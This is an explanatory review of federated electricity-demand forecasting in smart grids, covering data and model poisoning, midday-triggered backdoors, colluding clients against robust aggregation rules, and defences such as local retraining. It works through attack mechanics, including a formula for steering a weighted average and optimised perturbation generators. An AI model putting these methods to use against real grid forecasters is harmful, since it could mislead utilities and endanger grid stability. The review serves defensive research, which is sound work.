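# Federated Demand Forecasting in Smart Grids under Coordinated Poisoning and Evasion Attacks

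## How do smart meters train a shared demand forecast without sharing their data?

Short-term load forecasting predicts electricity demand from a few minutes to a few days ahead. Supply and demand on a grid must balance at every moment, so operators use these forecasts to arrange generation, purchases and storage in advance. Abbasi, González Briones and colleagues (2026), in *Regime-Aware Federated Aggregation (RAFA) for privacy-preserving energy load forecasting*, note that an error of 100 MW at the national level leads to the use of reserves and to balancing costs, and in extreme cases to instability. Utilities need forecasts for single homes and buildings to run demand response, in which customers shift their consumption when the grid is short of power, and to set prices that change through the day. The operator of a microgrid, a self-contained part of a city's network, uses them to plan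 how much power to take from the main grid, renewables or electric-car batteries.

A local demand forecast can be trained on smart meter records, which log consumption at intervals of a minute to an hour. These records also show when people are at home. Zhang, Rath and colleagues (2024) point out in their survey *Federated Learning for Smart Grid* that they can also reveal which appliances a household owns, and that a burglar could use both facts. Businesses have their own reasons for secrecy. In *Optimizing Federated Learning for Scalable Power-demand Forecasting in Microgrids*, Banerjee, Koti and colleagues (2025) give the example of a company whose power use spikes before a major release. But one customer's data are rarely enough to train a strong model, so a utility has much to gain from pooling records that its customers would rather keep private.

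Federated learning trains one model on many people's data without moving the data. McMahan, Moore and colleagues developed it at Google for mobile phones and described it in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). Each participant, or client, trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends only the changed model to a central server. On a grid, the client may be a smart meter, a building or a whole utility.

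Keeping the readings at home removes the most direct privacy risk, but some risk remains. Because the changed model depends on the readings, an attacker who sees it can recover some information about them, as Abbasi and colleagues acknowledge. Some designs also require clients to share a little data directly. In one variant tested by Banerjee and colleagues, clients upload about nine months of daily average consumption so that the server can group similar buildings.

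### One training round

Training proceeds in rounds, usually a hundred or more, and each round has the same steps:

1. The server picks some of the clients and sends them the current model. At the start its weights, the numbers that determine its forecasts, are usually random.
2. Each client trains that model on its own stored readings. In the microgrid study by Banerjee and colleagues, the model takes two hours of readings at 15-minute intervals and predicts the next hour. The client compares the prediction with what the building really used and adjusts the weights to shrink the error.
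3. The client sends its adjusted weights to the server. This message is the client's update.
4. The server averages the updates, and the average becomes the model for the next round.

The hardware demands are modest. Banerjee and colleagues ran 100 rounds of training on 30 Raspberry Pi computers, which they consider comparable in computing power to smart meters. Each round took 70 to 100 seconds, and the model sent over the network was 560 kilobytes. Training also used 450 megabytes of memory, which meters already installed may not have.

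The averaging rule that McMahan and colleagues introduced, federated averaging or FedAvg, gives each client a say in proportion to its data. If m clients take part, client k has nₖ training examples, and it returns the weight wₖ, the new shared weight is

w′ = (n₁w₁ + n₂w₂ + … + nₘwₘ) / (n₁ + n₂ + … + nₘ)

A toy forecaster might have a single weight, w, and predict that demand in the next half-hour will be w times demand in the last one. The server sends w = 0.50 to three households. Household A trains on 200 examples and returns 0.60. B and C train on 100 each and return 0.40 and 0.90. The server averages these values in proportion to the number of examples, so the new weight is (200 × 0.60 + 100 × 0.40 + 100 × 0.90) / 400 = 0.625. A real model has many more weights (15,361 in the small network of Abbasi and colleagues), and the server repeats the calculation for each one. Some systems,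 such as that of Banerjee and colleagues, count every building equally, which would give 0.633 here.

The server in this example receives 0.60, 0.40 and 0.90, and it has no readings to check them against. Plain averaging also puts no limit on how much one client can change the result. If household C had sent 4.90, the average would have been 1.625, and all three households would have received a forecaster that predicts demand will grow by more than 60% every half-hour.

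### Measuring forecast error

Two measures recur in this literature. Root mean squared error (RMSE) is the square root of the average squared miss, in the units of the load. Mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) is the average miss as a percentage of the true value. With true loads yᵢ and forecasts fᵢ over N intervals:

RMSE = √[ (1/N) Σ (yᵢ − fᵢ)² ]

MAPE = (100/N) Σ |yᵢ − fᵢ| / |yᵢ|

Suppose a home uses 2.0, 4.0 and 0.5 kWh in three successive intervals, and the forecasts were 2.5, 3.0 and 1.0 kWh. The errors are 0.5, 1.0 and 0.5 kWh, so the mean absolute error (MAE) is about 0.67 kWh. The mean squared error (MSE) is 1.5 / 3 = 0.5, and its square root, the RMSE, is about 0.71 kWh. The percentage errors are 25%, 25% and 100%, so their average, the MAPE, is 50%. The large error at the peak contributes most to the RMSE, whereas the MAPE comes mostly from a small error when the home used little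 electricity. The MAPE can become enormous for an empty house with almost no load, and it is undefined at zero load. An attack can therefore look severe by RMSE and mild by MAPE, or the reverse.

Forecasting models make sizeable errors even without an attacker, and any damage from an attack adds to them. Banerjee and colleagues trained models on 100 commercial buildings in each of three US states and tested them on thousands of buildings not used in training, including 39,291 in California. They report "accuracy", meaning 100% minus the MAPE. In California it fell from 91.9% for the first 15 minutes to 85.1% an hour ahead. Penalising errors at later steps more heavily during training raised the hour-ahead accuracy to 87.9% in California, but only from 76.0% to 76.7% in Florida.

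### Why households are hard to average

Averaging works best when all clients hold similar data. Data is "independent and identically distributed" (IID) when each sample is drawn independently from the same distribution. Household consumption data is non-IID because people get up at different times, heat their homes differently and own different appliances.

In *Initialization Is Critical*, Chen, Farhadi and colleagues (2026) compared half-hourly readings from 30 London households between July 2013 and February 2014. They fitted a simple weather model to each home and found that demand generally rose in the cold, but by widely varying amounts. The shape and timing of daily load also differed, in some cases greatly, from one home to another. When such homes train the same model, each moves the weights toward the values that best fit its own data, and the averaged result may not fit any home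 particularly well. This is usually called client drift.

In their test with ten of the households, five took part in each round, and the model predicted the next half-hour from the previous 48 readings. FedAvg ended with a mean squared error of 0.0720, against 0.0566 for a model trained on all the data in one place, so keeping the data apart raised the error by 27%. For one house the federated error was more than double the centralised one (0.0777 against 0.0337), while for another FedAvg was slightly more accurate. The highest household error was 22 times the lowest, though part of this gap may just reflect larger loads. With 30 households, federated training raised the overall error by 77% for the same type of model and by 39% for another type. All these figures are somewhat optimistic because Chen and colleagues report the best result on the test data at any point in training, from a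 single random seed.

Their main remedy is to pass the model from one household to the next within a round, so that each starts from the previous household's model, and to average at the end. This cut the ten-household error to 0.0633. However, if a household were compromised, the next one in the sequence would start from the compromised model. The experiments included no attackers, so they did not test this risk.

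When clients are more varied, FedAvg can do worse than a forecast that simply repeats the last reading. *Heterogeneity-aware personalised federated learning for household energy forecasting* (Das, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) combined nine homes with 13 separately metered load streams from a seven-storey office building. For forecasts 15 minutes ahead, FedAvg had an average RMSE of 0.451 and a MAPE of 61.0%, while repeating the last reading gave 0.412 and 44.0%. A variant that keeps each client's model close to the shared one reached 0.384 and 39.2%, so the problem was plain averaging more than federation. These results should be read with some caution because the table's average squared errors are the exact squares of its rounded average RMSEs, which a true average over 22 unlike clients would not produce.

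The problem also occurs at the scale of countries. Abbasi and colleagues treated eight European electricity zones as clients, using hourly demand data from 2019 to 2024. FedAvg's forecasts were off by 210.2 MW on average, slightly worse than the 204.0 MW when each zone trained alone. Collaboration improved the forecasts for Portugal but worsened them for France, which has a heavy winter heating load.

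The paper's own system, regime-aware federated aggregation (RAFA), adjusts the average when a client's behaviour changes. The server condenses each update to 256 numbers and measures its distance from the updates that all clients sent over the previous ten rounds. A client within a threshold distance keeps its normal FedAvg weight, but the weight shrinks exponentially as the distance grows past the threshold. At the default setting, a client two units over the threshold keeps about 37% of its weight before the server rescales the total. Each client also fine-tunes the last layer of its model locally.

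RAFA's forecasts missed by 185.4 MW on average, 11.8% less than FedAvg's. Abbasi and colleagues concede that this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the new averaging rule, because RAFA's clients used locally trained models while FedAvg's used the shared one. They still credit the rule with most of the gain. But most distances stayed below the threshold, where the two methods' averaging rules are identical, so local training probably accounts for a good part of the gain.

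RAFA never excludes a client entirely, because its designers treat an unusual update as a sign of real change, such as the fall in industrial demand during the 2022 energy crisis. A defender against sabotage has to treat the same update as a possible attack. This conflict arises in all work on robust aggregation, which uses averaging rules that limit the influence of outliers.

### Where an attacker can enter

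The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST (2025), divides attacks on predictive models by when they happen. Poisoning takes place during training and evasion during use. Laid out in time, the life of a federated forecaster offers these openings to someone who controls a client:

| Time | What happens | What the attacker can do |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Before a round | Meters store readings for training | Data poisoning: alter the readings |
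| 2. During a round | Clients train and send updates | Model poisoning: send a falsified update |
| 3. End of a round | The server averages; steps 1 to 3 repeat | Nothing new, but the damage now reaches every client |
| 4. In use | The finished model forecasts from fresh readings | Evasion: alter the readings that go into the forecast |

An attacker plants a backdoor in step 1 or 2 of the table, and it stays hidden until a chosen condition, the trigger, occurs in step 4. NIST notes that backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that require control of both the training data and the later inputs. In forecasting, the attacker may not need to control the later inputs, because a trigger such as a particular hour of the day occurs without the attacker's help. If a utility keeps retraining its model, a reading forged to mislead today's forecast may also end up in next month's training data.

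Researchers use the word "injection" for different acts. In power engineering, false data injection means feeding forged measurements to the grid operator, who need not be using machine learning. *Cyber-Physical Resilience Against Coordinated False-Data Injection Attacks in Smart Grids* (2026) describes the usual aim, which is to bias state estimation, the calculation that turns scattered measurements into a picture of the network's current condition. Zhang and colleagues use the same term for data poisoning, in an experiment where attackers degraded a federated forecaster by scaling clients' local data or adding noise to it. Wahyud (2025), in *Resilient Federated Learning Against Injection and Evasion Attacks in Edge Smart Grids*, uses "injection" for both faulty data and faulty model updates.

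The distinction matters because a plausibility check on meter readings might catch corrupted data but cannot detect a falsified update, which need not correspond to any data. From here on, "injection attack" means poisoning either data or updates during training. Sending forged measurements to an operator is still called "false data injection".

"Coordinated" also has two meanings. It usually describes several compromised devices that follow one plan, such as clients that agree on their falsified updates so that none stands out. Wahyud uses it for the combination of injection during training and evasion during use, which a single device could in principle carry out. Showing that a defence withstands colluding clients is therefore little evidence that it withstands a combined attack over time, and vice versa.

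To judge a study's results, a reader needs its threat model, which should state the attacker's aim, knowledge, access and limits. The aim may be to spoil all forecasts, push them in one direction or plant a backdoor. Knowledge ranges from white-box, where the attacker knows the whole system, to black-box, where the attacker can at most submit inputs and see the outputs. Access may include stored readings, outgoing updates, live inputs or several of these. Limits may cap the size of the change to a reading or the share of clients the attacker controls. Zhang and colleagues note that many defences assume attackers control fewer than half of the clients. In a simulation with ten clients, an attacker just under that limit controls four, but at a utility with a million meters, the attacker would have had to break into almost half a million.

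## How far can a few poisoned clients distort everyone's forecast?

Because plain averaging puts no limit on the size of any one update, a single client can cancel out the updates of all the others. Suppose ten clients count equally, and nine honest ones each send an update of +1 for one of the model's weights. If the tenth sends −9, the average is zero and the weight doesn't change. If it sends −19, the average is −1, so the weight falls by one unit when it should have risen by one.

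Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that the same trick works against any weighted average. Let the server compute λ₁V₁ + … + λₙVₙ, where each V is a client's update and each λ is the non-zero weight that the client carries. If the last client wants the result to be U, it sends

Vₙ = (U − λ₁V₁ − … − λₙ₋₁Vₙ₋₁) / λₙ

In the example, every λ is 0.1, and U = −1 gives (−1 − 0.9) / 0.1 = −19. A real model has thousands of weights, and the attacker repeats this calculation for each one.

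To hit U exactly, the attacker must know what the other clients sent, and Blanchard and colleagues assume it does. Without that knowledge, it can still wreck the model by sending a huge number, but it cannot steer the result precisely. The forgery must also grow with the number of clients. Cancelling 999 honest updates of +1 takes a forged update of −999, which would be easy to spot, but plain averaging does not check for it. Under FedAvg, a client that claims to hold more data gets a larger λ, so it needs a smaller forgery. The median of the original ten updates would still be +1, which is why some defences replace the average.

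### Poisoned readings against falsified updates

An attacker who can only alter readings is more limited in the updates it can send. In the earlier example with three households, household C honestly returned a weight of 0.90, and an update of 4.90 was enough to ruin the shared model. To reach 4.90 by training on a faked but continuous meter record, C would need the record to show demand rising almost fivefold every half-hour, from 0.5 kWh to 2.45, then 12, then 59 kWh, which is more than an ordinary house can draw.

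This limit weakens if the attacker can edit the training examples one by one. Each example pairs a past reading with the reading that followed it. If C divides the past readings by 5.4 and leaves the later ones unchanged, demand appears to jump in every pair, and honest training on these pairs returns about 4.9.

Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022) proved a general version of this result in *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks*. They studied personalised federated learning, in which each client keeps its own variant of the shared model, and assumed a convex loss, meaning an error surface shaped like a bowl. Under these conditions, an attacker who can choose its data freely can steer the shared model to any target it could reach by sending falsified updates that converge over time. Neural forecasters do not have convex losses, and a meter's readings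 have physical limits, so the result suggests a risk to grid forecasting but does not establish it. Farhadkhani and colleagues add that data poisoning is harder to expose than falsified updates, because the attacker can hand over its whole dataset and prove that it did every calculation correctly.

Falsified updates remain more harmful than poisoned data when the server uses a robust aggregation rule. *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* (Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues, 2025) measures stability by how much the trained model's error on any input can change when one honest training example changes. Low stability allows a larger gap between performance in training and on new data. With f hostile clients out of n, poisoned data reduce stability in proportion to f/(n − f). Once a third of the clients are hostile, falsified updates reduce it at least in proportion to √(f/(n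 − 2f)). For four hostile clients in ten, the two expressions equal 0.67 and 1.41. As the hostile share approaches one half, the first approaches 1 and the second grows without limit.

Both expressions are multiplied by unknown constants, and the proofs again assume a convex loss, so neither number is a forecast error. The reason for the gap carries over to forecasting more easily. A client that falsifies updates can send any values and change its behaviour mid-training, after seeing what the honest clients send, whereas a client that poisons data commits to a dataset beforehand and then follows the training protocol.

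Experiments on other tasks also found that falsified updates do more damage than poisoned data. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) reports attacks on plain averaging in systems with thousands of clients. On a benchmark of handwritten characters, poisoned data from 0.1% of clients lowered accuracy from 83.4% to 81.4%. Falsified updates from only 0.01% of clients lowered it to 73.4%, five times the drop with a tenth as many attackers. In smaller federations of up to a hundred organisations, data poisoning had no effect even on the plain average.

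Plain averaging can work better against some poisoned data than rules designed to resist poisoning. In *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2024) studied clients that falsify only the answers in their training examples, which in forecasting would be the demand to be predicted. They proved that plain averaging has a smaller worst-case error than leading robust rules when honest clients' data differ enough, and their experiments with 10% of clients poisoned supported this. Their tasks were classification, where a false answer must come from a fixed list of labels. A false meter reading could be any number, though a cap on plausible readings would limit it in a similar way.

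### Poisoning household forecasts

*Poisoning Attacks against Federated Learning in Load Forecasting of Smart Energy* (Qureshi, Kim and colleagues, 2022) is an early test of poisoning in electricity demand forecasting. According to *Data Poisoning* (Agah, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2024), a review of attacks on power systems, the model was a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a type of neural network built for sequences, and some clients sent poisoned weights to the server. *Towards secure federated learning for energy forecasting under adversarial attacks* (Sievers, Kumbhani and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple methods such as flipping signs or adding noise substantially reduced the model's accuracy. It calls this data poisoning, but sending falsified weights is model poisoning in the sense used here. Qureshi and colleagues also proposed a detector based on spectral clustering, which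 groups items by similarity.

Sievers and colleagues themselves poisoned only data. They used half-hourly records from 20 homes in New South Wales, taken from the Ausgrid dataset, which covers July 2010 to June 2013. Their models forecast each home's load, solar generation, and net load (load minus solar). They grouped the homes into random clusters of two, with one attacker in each. Training lasted three rounds, and further rounds brought no improvement. They tested a small standard neural network and a "mixture of experts", which blends the outputs of four small networks in proportions that depend on the input.

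The attacker altered the past energy readings in the training data but not the weather data or the target values. In the random version of the attack, it added a number drawn uniformly between −γ and +γ to every reading, with γ set to 0.3, 0.6 or 0.9 on normalised data. A model trained on these noisy readings learns to rely less on recent consumption when predicting the next reading, and this partly carries over to the forecasts for the honest home in the cluster.

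The learned version replaces random noise with an optimised change, ε. The attacker first trains a stand-in forecaster, f, on clean readings and freezes it. It then trains a second network, the generator, to choose ε for each input x with true outcome y so as to minimise

−‖y − f(x + ε)‖² + 0.0001 ‖ε‖²

The first term rewards the generator when the stand-in makes large errors, and the second mildly penalises large changes. The same limits of ±γ apply. An attacker could also use a similar generator for evasion, by forging inputs to a finished model. Sievers and colleagues call their method a generative adversarial network (GAN), but it has no discriminator, the part of a GAN that pushes forgeries to resemble real data.

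The honest homes' RMSE rose by these amounts over a federated model trained without an attack:

| γ | Load: random | Load: learned | Solar: random | Solar: learned | Net load: random | Net load: learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4.4% | 19.6% | 10.4% | 41.2% | 6.9% | 25.4% |
| 0.6 | 13.7% | 25.9% | 25.6% | 92.8% | 22.4% | 49.2% |
| 0.9 | 20.1% | 45.7% | 41.5% | 131.4% | 27.1% | 26.8% |

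At the highest setting, error increased in 93% of honest homes under random noise and in 97% under learned noise. Solar forecasts worsened most. Sievers and colleagues suggest that this is because solar output follows much the same curve at every home, so a distortion learned at one transfers to others, whereas each household's load is irregular in its own way. The mixture of experts was less affected than the standard network, with learned noise raising its load error by 38% rather than 62%. The attackers' own forecasts also got worse, by 48% for load, so a household that attacked its neighbour would need to keep a clean model for itself to avoid the damage.

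The table shows that learned noise did less harm to net-load forecasts at 0.9 than at 0.6, which is odd because the generator had more freedom at 0.9. Sievers and colleagues note that the two attacks converge at 0.9 but do not explain why the learned one weakened. They report how errors vary between buildings but not between repeated runs, so chance may account for some of the smaller differences. Some of the paper's numbers also conflict. For load under random noise, it gives errors of 0.122 and 0.125 for the two types of model but an overall average of 0.1386, which is higher than either.

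### A backdoor that opens at midday

The second attack in the study uses the time of day as its trigger. The attacker alters only the training examples from 10:30 to 12:30, four of the day's 48 half-hours, so that the shared model fails in that window and works normally otherwise.

Most work on backdoored forecasters uses a different design. In the standard version, described in *Mind the Intention* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026), the attacker hides a pattern in the recent readings and the model responds with a forecast that the attacker chose in advance. The first attack of this kind on forecasting models was BackTime in 2024, according to *TimeGuard* (2026), a paper on defences. The threat model in *Beyond Immediate Activation* (2026) gives the attacker the entire training dataset, which no single client has in federated learning. The midday attack requires much less access but achieves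 less. It makes forecasts worse in the window, but the attacker can't choose whether they are too high or too low, a choice that would matter to someone trying to profit from the error or overload a line.

At γ = 0.9, the honest homes' RMSE changed as follows:

| Forecast | Random: in window | Random: rest of day | Learned: in window | Learned: rest of day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Load | +13.8% | +4.5% | +9.1% | +1.9% |
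| Solar | +17.6% | +16.9% | +48.0% | +24.7% |
| Net load | +23.8% | +4.3% | +26.5% | +4.2% |

For load and net load, the backdoor's damage stayed mostly inside the window, but the solar backdoor also did a lot of damage outside it. Random noise did almost the same relative damage all day, so a utility would probably notice a general loss of accuracy.

The abstract describes the learned attacks as consistently more effective than random noise, but in the backdoor results for load, random noise was more effective at all three noise levels. The damage to load forecasts was also modest in absolute terms. Load in these homes is easier to predict in the late morning, when the clean model's RMSE is 0.076, compared with 0.099 for the rest of the day. The stronger attack raised the late-morning error to 0.087, still below the clean model's error for the rest of the day. Sievers and colleagues point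 out that an attacker would do more harm by choosing hours when the grid is congested.

The paper also gives a range of errors across individual homes for the backdoor, but these figures repeat the ranges from the poisoning experiment. They cannot be right, because the lowest load error listed for the learned attack is 0.124, well above the average of 0.084 in the results table.

### Four defences

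Sievers and colleagues then tested four defences at γ = 0.9:

- **Larger clusters:** five homes train together instead of two, still with one attacker.
- **Weighting by validation loss:** the average gives less weight to a client whose model does badly on validation data, which are readings held back from training.
- **Local retraining:** each honest home trains the finished shared model further on its own data, for up to 50 passes.
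- **All three combined.**

The table gives the honest homes' RMSE relative to the clean federated model, first for random noise and then for learned noise. The backdoor columns cover only the attacked window. Their undefended figures differ slightly from those above because the paper reports two sets.

| Defence | Poisoning: load | Poisoning: solar | Backdoor: load | Backdoor: solar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
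| None | +20.1% / +45.7% | +41.5% / +131.4% | +13.6% / +9.9% | +15.8% / +44.6% |
| Clusters of five | +3.3% / +1.1% | +19.2% / +35.4% | −1.0% / −3.5% | +10.7% / +14.5% |
| Weighting | +16.9% / +3.7% | +17.2% / +2.3% | +12.3% / +12.8% | +12.5% / +10.4% |
| Retraining | −11.4% / −11.2% | −1.0% / −1.9% | −3.9% / −4.2% | −0.3% / −0.4% |
| Combined | −17.2% / −16.9% | +2.2% / +1.2% | −11.6% / −12.3% | +0.8% / +0.9% |

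Increasing the cluster size from two homes to five removed 83% of the added load error under random poisoning and 98% under learned poisoning. Dilution explains part of this, since the attacker's share of the average fell from a half to a fifth. But a cluster of five also trains on more honest data, which should help even when nobody attacks. In the backdoor test, the load error fell below that of the clean model, which dilution alone cannot achieve. A clean run with clusters of five would separate the two effects, but the paper does not include one. The group of honest homes also changes with cluster size. With one attacker per cluster, 20 homes include 10 honest ones when grouped in pairs and 16 when grouped in fives.

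Weighting worked well against learned poisoning but poorly against random noise, except for solar. It did little against the load backdoor and made some results worse. For example, for net load under the random backdoor, error in the window rose 27.9% with weighting and 22.2% without. A likely reason is that the window covers only a twelfth of the day, so a model that fails there can still score well on validation data from all hours.

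Sievers and colleagues describe a trusted validation set when they introduce the method, but in the experiment they scale each client's contribution by its local validation loss. If clients calculate and report that loss themselves, an attacker can report a low one.

Local retraining was the most reliable single defence. It brought the error of every poisoned forecast down to the clean model's level or lower, and the net load error fell to about 13% below the clean model's. Adding the other two defences further improved the load and net load forecasts but made the solar forecasts slightly worse.

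### How much of this would carry over to a real grid?

Sievers and colleagues conclude that "even a single compromised client" can distort predictions across a cluster, but the clusters behind that finding had only two members. Ten of the 20 homes were hostile, far more than a utility would normally worry about, and the paper presents the small clusters as a deliberate stress test. The clusters of five, with 20% hostile, are closer to a realistic case, and their load error rose by only 1% to 3%. Shejwalkar and colleagues saw little damage from data poisoning at a share of 0.1%. The household experiment did not test shares between 0.1% and 20%, or several attackers coordinating within one cluster.

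The noise was also very large. The paper does not state the range of the normalised data, but errors of around 0.1 suggest that readings ran from 0 to 1. On that scale, a change of 0.9 can make an empty house appear to be using nearly as much power as at its record peak. It can also produce negative consumption or solar generation at midnight. A plausibility check would catch such readings, but it has to run on the meter before training, where an attacker with full control could switch it off. The results at γ = 0.3 are more relevant to a careful attacker, though a change of up to 30% of the full range is still large. At that level, poisoning raised load error by 4% with random noise and 20% with learned noise.

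For load, retraining beat the clean federated model by 11%, so the clean model was a poor fit for these homes even without an attack. The errors after retraining also barely depended on the starting model. The two poisoned load models had errors of 0.1386 and 0.1685 before retraining, and 0.1023 and 0.1027 after. For solar, the errors fell from 0.0952 and 0.1571 to 0.0667 and 0.0666. Retraining seems to have erased nearly everything the homes received from the server, including anything useful they had learned from each other.

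If so, each home might have done as well by training alone from the start. Sievers and colleagues do not report a local-only model, which would test this directly. They also leave out a clean federated model with retraining, which would show how much of the 11% comes from personalising the model and how much the attack still reduces accuracy after retraining. The combined defence had a lower load error than retraining alone, 0.096 against 0.102, so sharing with four other homes may have helped somewhat, but the change in which homes count as honest could also explain the difference.

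Plain FedAvg also did no better than separate training in the European test by Abbasi and colleagues. The shortage of data that Chen and colleagues give as the reason for federating was less of a concern for the Australian homes, because 70% of three years of half-hourly readings is almost 37,000 per home.

Shejwalkar and colleagues do not count personalisation, which retrains the shared model on each client's own data, as a separate defence because it cannot improve results when the shared model is badly corrupted. In the household study, however, it repaired a solar model whose error had more than doubled, probably because the networks were small and each home had enough clean data to train one almost from scratch. Retraining would give the least protection to newly installed meters with only a few weeks of readings, which have the most to gain from a shared model.

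## Can the server filter out poisoned updates when the attackers collude?

A server can replace the plain average with a robust aggregation rule, which stops an attack in which one client sends a huge number. Such rules work less well against attackers who agree to send a value that an honest household might have sent.

### Four ways to replace the average

The table lists four common rules for n clients, f of which are hostile. Researchers call hostile clients "Byzantine", meaning they may send anything.

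| Rule | How the server combines the updates | Hostile share it tolerates | Out of ten clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinate-wise median | Takes the middle value of each weight separately | Below 1/2 | 4 |
| Trimmed mean | For each weight, drops the b highest and b lowest values and averages the rest | Up to b/n, with b below n/2 | b, at most 4 |
| Krum | Keeps the one update with the smallest sum of squared distances to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours | Below (n − 2)/2n | 3 |
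| Sign-based voting | Counts how many clients want to raise or lower each weight, and moves it one fixed step in the winning direction | Below 1/2 if honest clients agree | 4 |

The first three rules tolerate attackers only in the sense that attackers can't push the result arbitrarily far from the honest updates, though they may still push it some distance. For voting, tolerating attackers means that the honest direction wins the vote.

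Blanchard and colleagues proposed Krum in the same paper that showed the weakness of averaging. Because Krum keeps only one update, many systems use multi-Krum, which averages several of the best-scoring updates. The operator must guess the number of attackers in advance to set f in Krum or b in the trimmed mean.

The median and the trimmed mean are calculated separately for each weight. Zhang and Sikdar point out in *Targeted Adversarial Poisoning Attack Against Robust Aggregation in Federated Learning* (2025) that attackers can therefore keep every weight within the normal range while the combination does harm. Krum compares whole updates, but ordinary differences in thousands of other weights can hide a large change to one.

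### Colluding on a plausible value

Suppose six honest households send these updates for one weight: 0.4, 0.7, 0.9, 1.1, 1.3 and 1.6. Their average and median are both 1.0. If four hostile clients join and each sends −1,000, the average drops to about −399. The median falls only to 0.55, halfway between 0.4 and 0.7, which are now the fifth and sixth of the ten values.

If all four send 0.4 instead, the median is still 0.55. The attack is just as effective with this plausible value, and an outlier check can't catch the attackers because an honest household sent the same number.

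The attackers do have to agree on which direction to move the median. Four attackers who chose values independently might send 0.4, 0.5, 1.5 and 1.6, and the median would stay at 1.0.

The other rules respond to the four copies of 0.4 as follows:

- The trimmed mean with b = 4 also gives 0.55, because it leaves only the two middle values. With b = 2, it gives 0.65.
- Krum picks 0.4, because the forgeries lie at zero distance from each other. Four hostile clients in ten is beyond Krum's limit, but it also picks 0.4 with three colluders among nine clients, which is within the limit. The median of those nine values is 0.7.
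- Sign-based voting raises the weight, as it should. It would do so even if the four voted to lower it, by six votes to four.
- The plain average gives 0.76, closer to the honest 1.0 than the median, the trimmed mean or Krum. Its weakness is that nothing obliges the attackers to stop at 0.4.

Two standard test attacks based on this idea appear in *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?* (2026), a study of federated learning among hospitals. "A Little Is Enough" sets each weight a chosen number of standard deviations below the honest average. In the example, 0.4 is about one and a half standard deviations below. "Inner product manipulation" reverses the sign of the honest average and halves it, which gives −0.5 in the example, small enough to pass a limit on the size of updates. Both attacks require some knowledge of what honest clients send. Attackers who control real meters could estimate this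 by training honestly on those meters' readings.

### Why varied households lower the limit

If the six honest updates had all been between 0.95 and 1.05, the colluders could have moved the median by at most 0.05, however large their forged values were. They moved it by 0.45 because the honest values were so far apart. *SpectralKrum* (2025) notes that most guarantees for robust rules assume honest updates cluster tightly around a common mean. The London households compared by Chen and colleagues show that this assumption fits residential demand poorly.

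Theorists put a number on this. They rate a rule by a coefficient κ such that, whatever f hostile clients send,

(distance from the rule's result to the honest average)² ≤ κ × (variance of the honest updates)

In the example, the variance is 0.153 and the squared distance is 0.45² = 0.2025, so κ for the median must be at least 1.3 when four of ten clients are hostile. For the same κ, doubling the spread of the honest updates doubles the error the attackers may cause.

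The spread also changes during training. A common assumption is that the variance of the honest updates never exceeds G² + B² × (size of the average honest update)². G captures the disagreement that remains once the shared model fits the group as well as it can. B captures how much more the clients disagree while the model is still far from that point. Under this assumption, no algorithm can tolerate a hostile share above

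1 / (2 + B²)

*On the Gradient Heterogeneity Dynamics of Adversarially Robust Federated Regression* (Toso, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) discusses this earlier result, in which the limit falls from one half at B = 0 to one third at B = 1 and one sixth at B = 2. *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* (2026) explains that this happens because the server cannot distinguish a hostile client from an honest one whose data are unusual.

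Below the limit, the unavoidable error is at least proportional to

G² × (f/n) / (1 − (2 + B²) × f/n)

For B = 1, the factor that multiplies G² is 0.14 when 10% of clients are hostile, 0.5 at 20% and 3 at 30%. Another ten percentage points of attackers therefore does far more damage when their share is already close to the limit.

Toso and colleagues analyse regression, the task of predicting a number, which includes load forecasting. They find that a large B can be a side effect of having too little data. If each client draws τ new samples in every round, B² shrinks in proportion to 1/τ, so with enough data, a good robust rule can again handle any hostile share below one half. But part of the error remains however much data the clients collect. This part is proportional to κ times the average squared difference between the models that would suit each honest client best. A hostile minority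 can therefore still bias the result, and the bias grows with the differences between households.

Meters don't meet the conditions of this proof. It requires new, independent samples in every round, but a meter reuses the same stored readings, and demand in one half-hour resembles demand in the next. It also requires the inputs to have the same basic statistics at every client, but a forecaster's inputs are past loads, which differ from home to home.

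One remedy is to stop requiring every client to use the same model. In *Byzantine-Robust Federated Representation Learning* (2026), Toso, Anderson and colleagues propose a design in which clients share the lower layers of the network through a robust aggregation rule, and each client keeps its own final layer. In their error bound, differences between clients add no lasting error.

Another remedy is to mix the updates before applying the rule, which narrows their spread. "Bucketing" averages them in small random groups, and "nearest neighbour mixing" replaces each update with an average of those closest to it. However, a hostile update contaminates any average that includes it. According to *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* (2026), bucketing in pairs can cut the share of attackers the rule can tolerate from one half to one quarter.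 For example, if ten clients are grouped into five pairs, three attackers in different pairs contaminate a majority of the pairs. The same paper finds nearest neighbour mixing helpful when the share of attackers is small.

Sign-based voting is also easier to attack when households differ. If only a share p of the honest clients agree on the right direction, the attackers win the vote once they make up more than (2p − 1)/(2p) of all clients. This threshold is one half if all honest clients agree, but a quarter if two thirds of them do.

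### A test of sign voting on household demand

Husnoo, Anwar and colleagues (2022), in *A Secure Federated Learning Framework for Residential Short Term Load Forecasting*, tested sign voting on data from Australian homes several years before the household experiments by Sievers and colleagues. They used half-hourly consumption from July 2012 to June 2013 for 210 of the 300 customers in the Ausgrid dataset, and divided this data equally among ten clients. The clients trained a network that combines an LSTM with convolutional layers, which pick out local patterns.

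The undefended system averaged the clients' gradients, which give the direction and size of each client's proposed change to every weight. In the defended system, clients sent only the signs of their gradients, so a proposed increase of 1,000 in a weight had the same influence as a proposed increase of 0.001.

Husnoo and colleagues describe three threat models:

1. Data poisoning: hostile clients add a disturbance to a random part of their own training inputs. They know the training method and the model's design but cannot touch other clients' data.
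2. Model poisoning: hostile clients send falsified updates, which they may coordinate.
3. Collusion: a group of hostile clients coordinates both methods.

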